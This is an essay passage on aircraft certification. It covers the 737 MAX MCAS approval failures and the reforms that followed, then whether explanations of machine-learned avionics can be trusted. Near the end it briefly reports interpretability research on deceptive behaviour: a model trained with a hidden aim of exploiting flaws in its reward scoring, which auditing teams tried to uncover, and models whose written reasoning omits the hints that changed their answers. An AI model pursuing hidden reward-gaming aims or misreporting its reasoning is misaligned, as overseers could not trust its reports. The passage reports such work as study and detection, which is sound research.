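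Full disclosure would not have been enough if the people who received it had no power to act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a dispute over whether debris from a burst engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, thought the design did not comply, but FAA managers approved it. In February 2019 FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of some lightning protection from the wings of the 787, and managers overruled them a week later. Managers are entitled to do so, and neither decision has been shown to have caused an accident, but in both cases the specialists' understanding of the design did not prevent its approval.

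Boeing had financial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It was rushing to compete with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Cost also influenced the design. In 2013, for example, managers rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator that could have been checked against the sensors.

The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The House committee took this as proof that the process was broken, since two planes of a design that complied with the rules had crashed within five months. Incentives do not explain how the design was approved without anyone breaking the rules. The procedure required many documents, each of which someone could check against a rule, but it didn't require any one person to explain how MCAS would behave with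 a bad sensor and a surprised crew. Commercial pressure then gave the people who each understood part of the system little reason to combine what they knew. According to the committee, even Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

The 737 MAX is the most serious evidence against a regime that relies on assessors' understanding, because the regime failed on a simple design. The case supports Bloomfield's worry that people mistake familiarity for understanding. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. An FAA official working from a summary would have struggled to write the personal statement that Bloomfield proposes.

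### Whether tests would have done better

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem, because the danger appeared only when a vane gave a false reading, which is rare. By the 3 ÷ T rule, 2,000 failure-free flight hours can show only that failures are rarer than about one in 670 hours. The MAX also carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, so the problem did not show up in early service either.

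Tests of sensor failures could have found the problem much sooner. A tester could have made each sensor give a false reading in turn, with all the resulting alarms, and watched how ordinary airline crews coped without being told what to expect. This requires a list of the sensors but no knowledge of the code, and it takes far less effort than searching for failures at random.

Boeing never marked MCAS for special attention to human factors, so nobody designed certification tests of how crews would handle it. Nobody reassessed crew workload after a false angle-of-attack reading either, although MCAS would now add to that workload. Test pilots know which malfunction they are about to face and how to respond, and the pilots who evaluated the MAX for the FAA were not typical of those who would fly it.

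In one required test, pilots had to show that they could control the aircraft after the stabilizer had run the wrong way for three seconds. Boeing used the ordinary trim speed of 0.2 degrees per second, so the stabilizer moved 0.6 degrees. At the speed of MCAS it would have moved 0.81 degrees, and a full MCAS activation moved it 2.5 degrees. Crews who cut the power to the stabilizer had to turn it back by hand with a wheel, which becomes very stiff at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

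Behavioural evidence is also useful to an authority only if applicants report it. The ten-second response in 2012 was a behavioural result that pointed directly at the flaw, but Boeing did not share it. An authority that relied on tests but let applicants choose which results to submit would have been no better informed.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to update the flight manual with instructions for handling a runaway stabilizer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA engineers then estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years.

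Fifteen crashes is about 30 times the number expected at the limit for a catastrophic failure. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, five times the size of the earlier example, a failure condition at that limit would be expected to occur 0.5 times.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, relying on the new instructions to reduce the risk. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The Ethiopian crew is the only one known to have faced the malfunction after that. The pilots used the cut-out switches but could not turn the trim wheel by hand, and the aircraft crashed.

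The agency produced this estimate within about five weeks of the crash, and it was more realistic than anything in the original certification. The FAA had learned from the accident that an activation could be catastrophic, which it had not learned from the safety documents. But the estimate had the same weakness as the original certification, because it still depended on a guess about how pilots would respond.

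### What changed

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and others had done so, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both vanes and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high angle of attack, and it never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. These changes remove the single-sensor trigger and the repeated activations, so safety depends much less on pilots responding quickly. Pilots must also train in a simulator that includes MCAS.

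The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires applicants to tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command, including how that system can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about pilots' behaviour. Had either provision been in force when the FAA certified the MAX, it should have brought MCAS to the attention of the agency's specialists.

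The Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that applicants could still use "geriatric guidance" because the FAA had not acted on safety-assessment recommendations dating from 2001. The FAA acted on them in its 2024 rule on system safety assessments, which sets consistent criteria across aircraft systems and turns the ban on single failures with catastrophic results from guidance into regulation. On its own, that ban would not have stopped MCAS, because it depends on correct hazard ratings and Boeing had not rated the failure catastrophic.

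The FAA has now certified the last two MAX models under the reformed process. It certified the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, and required changes to the flight-control software. It certified the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the MAX 10 is the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 law, after nearly 1,000 test flights.

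In July, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that flight testing was 100 percent complete and the system safety assessments were 32 percent complete, so flight testing was not what held the MAX 10 up at the end. That suggests the FAA was no longer treating the assessments as a formality. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticised Boeing for using such documents to record a finished design instead of using them to shape it. The percentages can't show whether Boeing has stopped doing this, because it may have done the analysis long before it closed the paperwork.

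The MAX 10 has an enhanced system for detecting false angle-of-attack readings, and the deadlines for adding it to the rest of the fleet run from the MAX 10's approval. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have the system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. MAX aircraft already in service must have both by October 2029.

Some of the old arrangements remain. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 are still legally amendments to the 1967 design. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its recommendations as open, one to update the Changed Product Rule and one on the role of the FAA group that evaluates how crews will operate an aircraft. According to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, Boeing's staff can again inspect individual MAX jets and issue their airworthiness certificates, a power the FAA took away in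 2019 and restored after reviewing the quality of Boeing's production. These inspections check whether each aircraft matches the approved design, not whether the design is safe.

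## Whether explanations of machine-learned components can be relied on

Boeing could have explained MCAS to the FAA in a paragraph, but not even the engineers who train a large neural network can explain it that briefly. Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence about the network's training data and performance, as well as explanations. Researchers have been testing whether such explanations accurately describe the network and whether they help the people who read them.

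### What the FAA's methods assume

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that conventional techniques "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". Training breaks the chain from broad requirements to detailed ones, because the learned weights serve as the most detailed requirements but nobody derived them from the broader ones. Engineers can still show that the code runs the network correctly and trace that code back to the weights, but no further.

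The problem also affects the safety assessment. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can go wrong and work out the consequences. The FAA notes that nobody may be able to identify how a learned component will misbehave, so the list has no obvious starting point. The agency suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft, which replaces some mechanistic evidence with behavioural evidence.

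The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for networks that no longer change once in service, because the rules specify what a system must achieve, not how. Systems that keep learning in flight are a research topic. In either case, the designer is responsible for the system, even without being able to fully explain it. The FAA's solution is to start where mistakes matter least, such as on small drones, and move to higher-risk uses as experience accumulates.

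In an early project, Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, trained a compact neural network to suggest the best cruising altitude to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that Collins chose this function because it is only advisory and rates level D. The company described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a way for such evidence to satisfy its rules. The evidence the paper lists is about data, process and performance. Engineers can also check the network against a conventional algorithm that does the same job, which they could not do for a network that recognises runways.

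### EASA's objectives

The European agency, EASA, began with general guidance instead of a particular product. It set out this guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The central idea is learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to components that learn. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, copes with data it has not seen, and tolerates disturbances. EASA describes this as opening the "AI black box" as much as practicable.

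Explainability is a separate requirement. EASA defines it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, about how a system produces its results. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need a detailed view of the system's internal workings, while a pilot needs a much shorter explanation in time to act on it. The objectives for the technical audience, along with two of the learning assurance objectives, are roughly as follows.

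| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DM-08 | Verify that the data are complete and represent the operational design domain |
| LM-04 | Put numbers on how well the model will perform on data it has not seen |
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | Identify who needs explanations, and of what |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in each output |
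| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Make it check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of those checks |

Only the first three explainability objectives require what most people would call an explanation. An applicant could meet the rest without knowing how the network works, since they amount to warnings and data recording. EXP-02 is the most demanding because its explanations should help to show the "absence of unintended behaviours". EASA suggests techniques such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. It gives these as examples and expects better techniques to emerge.

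EASA also concedes that applicants may be unable to explain how a learned component works well enough to meet every objective. They must then address the remaining risk another way, such as with a monitor or backup. EASA's firmest safeguard is a limit on use. The agency said it would at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only if they contained nothing at level A or B. Systems that learn without labels could go no higher than level D. Applicants also could not lower the level of a part inside a learned component by citing the protection around it.

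### How much the numbers can carry

LM-04 asks for what statisticians call a generalisation bound. A simple one applies to a finished model that engineers test on n new examples, drawn independently from the conditions of use. With 95 percent confidence,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n).

The added term is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 0.12 for a million. If the network made very few errors on the test, a sharper formula would give a smaller margin, close to the one from the 3 ÷ n rule. Like that rule, any such bound applies only to the mix of conditions tested. It also limits only the average error rate, so a network could meet it and still fail on nearly every approach to one snow-covered airport.

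EASA therefore wants evidence that the data cover the whole operational design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking how much data falls in each. Five conditions, such as altitude, distance and sun angle, with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, and 12 conditions give a trillion. The boxes also describe only conditions that someone has thought of, which was the weakness of the driving scenarios too.

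*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify a network over a large range of inputs. It turns to proofs about networks, which so far work best when someone can describe the dangerous cases numerically. That is hard to do for camera images, which leaves a gap in the evidence that explanations might be expected to fill.

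### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules, written in response to the European Union's AI Act, set general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would limit how critical such systems may be at first, and would not allow them to keep learning in service. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said black-box systems are unsuitable for use in aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

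Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Until then, EASA has no binding AI-specific rules, and early applicants negotiate project by project, as they do in the United States.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. The applicant shows that the system produced an output inside the declared limits,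 instead of showing which rule produced it. According to the essay, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic.

The industry standard meant to supply the detail is late. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing it since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the design of a learned model as "not directly understandable by humans". The draft covers only models trained beforehand on labelled examples, up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but at the end of October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft with a target of 31 December.

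For air traffic systems, which have their own scale, the draft would admit software one grade more critical than EASA said in 2024 it would accept. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) was more cautious, saying it could not yet prescribe how to resolve the difficulties of verifying AI without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection provided by the rest of the system.

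None of these bodies expects a safety argument to rest on explanations alone, but all of them give transparency a role. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the explanations are accurate and whether people can use them.

### A model that doctors could correct

The best-known case for understanding a learned model is the 1990s pneumonia study in which asthma seemed to protect patients because hospitals treated asthmatics so quickly. Neural networks scored 0.86 on a standard measure of accuracy, and logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, scored 0.77. The measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Choosing a readable model therefore seemed to mean giving up a good deal of accuracy.

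Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their model calculates risk as a sum:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + … + a few terms for pairs of factors.

The computer learns the shape of each f from the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. In an invented example, if asthma adds −0.3 to the score, it multiplies the odds of death by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, whatever the patient's other details. A doctor who sees on the graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk knows at once that something is wrong.

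The model scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is hard to interpret. The asthma pattern appeared again, and patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain also seemed safer than others, probably for the same reason. An expert can remove the faulty term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model.

London's rule of confining a system to its tested task helps only if the testers notice when the task has changed, and a graph like this can show them that it has. This is the strongest evidence for readable models, because the explanation revealed a fault that accuracy tests on the same hospital records could not have revealed.

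### Rudin's argument

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model always agreed with the first, people could use it instead. But if it agrees 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one case in ten, and people relying on it don't know which.

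Rudin also denies that a model usually has to be opaque to be accurate, at least for data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of previous arrests. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and she argues that a set that large is likely to contain a simple one. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program used in American criminal justice to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. Its workings are secret, but Rudin's group found a model that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. That model predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

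An assessor can check a rule like that in a minute and see what it leaves out. In aviation, the advice would apply to something like the cruising-altitude function, where an engineer could ask whether a table or a fitted formula would be enough.

Models that are interpretable by design are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that justify each answer by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training examples, so that a bird is assigned to a species because its head resembles a stored head. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that such a network's measure of similarity could differ from a person's, and that compressing an image could change it even though people barely notice the compression. A reader shown two similar heads may therefore be wrong to assume that the network responded to the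 similarity the reader sees.

### Explanations that outlast the network

A good experiment also supports the use of explanations added after training. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten said they would trust it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the answers, only three said so. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

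In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined whether saliency maps can be trusted in general. They took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. A network damaged like this can no longer recognise anything, so a map that explains its reasoning should change completely.

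Two popular kinds of saliency map, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's higher layers. Some maps also looked much the same when the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the pictures. These methods behaved rather like an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People found the maps convincing because they expect to see outlines of the object.

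The plainer gradient and Grad-CAM methods passed the test, but passing is a minimum that an assessor could reasonably demand of any explanation in an application. In a 2022 paper, the same group tested methods on a task closer to an assessor's. They trained models to rely on misleading signals in the data and checked whether explanations revealed this to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tried were ineffective at this, particularly when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some also wrongly suggested that a sound model depended on a misleading signal.

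The wolf experiment therefore worked under favourable conditions. Explanations can confirm a suspicion, but someone has to have the suspicion first, and assessors worry most about failures that nobody has suspected.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that decisions about individual patients should rely on thorough testing in the hospitals where a system will work, rather than on explanations of its output. Their example is a heat map over a chest X-ray that a network has labelled as pneumonia. The bright patch shows which part of the image influenced the network's output, but not whether the network responded to fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or some feature that means nothing to a doctor. People assume it responded to whatever they would have looked for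 themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues do support using explanations to help developers find faults and audit systems.

### What people do with a transparent model

Even a faithful explanation has to help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments on this with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with advice from a simple formula, which used either two or eight features and multiplied each by a fixed amount. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula.

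People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. The study also included unusual apartments on which the formula was badly wrong, such as a small one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than those who could not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from how odd the flat was.

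In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions about product reviews and law-school entrance tests, with and without explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did not improve the combined performance of person and AI beyond what showing the AI's confidence already achieved.

These experiments used people recruited online for short tasks. Certification specialists have months and are supposed to look for problems, so the results bear more on EASA's explanations for pilots than on those for authorities. A pilot under pressure, like the apartment raters, has little time and an answer already on the screen. One finalist at EASA's conference in September 2026 was a cockpit program meant to make its reasoning traceable while the crew decides. Applicants who claim a safety benefit from such a display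 would need to measure whether crews reject bad advice more often with it than without it. On oversight, EASA (2026) similarly warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Reading the network itself

Since about 2020 a growing field, mechanistic interpretability, has tried to work out what the parts of a network compute, much as an engineer might recover a design from a finished chip. The difficulty is that a single unit in a large network usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a long dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and describes the network's internal state x at any moment as

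x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

with nearly all the amounts a set to zero. If the method works, each of the few patterns that remain has a meaning that a person can name.

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic used a related method to trace computations in one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated patterns for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed accordingly.

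The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simplified model they used for tracing produced the same next word as the real one only about half the time. Even for short prompts, an account took hours of work and captured only part of the computation.

The study also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the method children learn in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one, but internally one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. That year, other Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. An applicant should not offer a language model's stated reasons as evidence of how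 it works.

Other results from 2025 were discouraging. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal state. A simple statistical classifier outperformed detectors built on sparse autoencoders, including on kinds of request missing from the training examples, and the group gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders twice on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one large case, the two autoencoders shared only about 30 percent of the patterns they learned. Two assessors could therefore receive different explanations of the same network, with neither obviously wrong.

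Thomas Heap and colleagues then applied the idea behind Adebayo's check to sparse autoencoders. They ran the autoencoders on language models with random weights, and a standard automatic score for how understandable the patterns they found are was about the same as for trained models. A high score is therefore not evidence that the method has found anything the network learned.

Some work on tasks closer to an assessor's has succeeded. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim, to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring used during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions. The successful teams used several methods, including searches through the training data, so the result supports giving assessors wide access more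 than it supports any one tool.

Another approach is to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. In November 2025 OpenAI described language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar capability, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. That is a serious drawback for a chatbot, but perhaps not for a small network on an aircraft.

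### What such evidence could support

*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes that explanations could be used to inspect learned models, much as engineers inspect physical structures, by showing whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations. It would test the explanations against known physics, such as conservation laws. The comparison is apt, but aircraft inspectors know how large a crack their instruments can miss, whereas nobody has comparable figures for most methods of explaining networks. The experiments above suggest that these methods often miss problems.

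An explanation that reveals a fault is useful to an applicant because the fault is easy to confirm. If an explanation suggests that a runway detector relies on the painted numbers, engineers can erase the numbers from test images and see whether it still finds the runway. Because the evidence comes from the test, an unreliable explanation method wastes only some effort. The same procedure can support a limited positive claim. If the detector still finds the runway when engineers change the numbers, the surroundings and the colour of the grass, but fails when they remove the runway's edges, an assessor has some reason to expect it to work at an airport with unfamiliar numbering.

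It is much harder to show that the network does nothing unexpected, because that depends on the parts nobody has explained. If an explanation accounts for 95 percent of a component's behaviour, the component's dangerous errors could all lie in the other 5 percent, and the failure rate permitted at level A is many orders of magnitude lower than 5 percent. EASA hopes that explanations will help to show the absence of unintended behaviour, but none of the measured methods goes that far.

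Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of how tiny networks work to prove that the networks' accuracy is at least a certain figure. The networks in their 2024 paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Trying every list would also establish a network's accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length, and the proofs based on explanations are shorter. A computer can check these proofs, so nobody has to trust the explanation. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guaranteed figure is lower.

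"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. An explanation can therefore be scored by the guarantee it supports, regardless of how persuasive it seems. The obstacle to using this method on larger networks is that small unexplained effects in each part add up until the guarantee is worthless.

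For a small network with physical inputs, such as the one that advises on cruising altitude, an applicant might combine this kind of proof with a comparison against the conventional algorithm. For a network that interprets camera images, the evidence from inside the network is more limited. It can direct testers to likely weaknesses, and it can be used in a monitor that warns when the network's internal state differs from those seen in training, which would help with EXP-05. An assessor would still have to judge that monitor by how often it misses unfamiliar inputs in tests.
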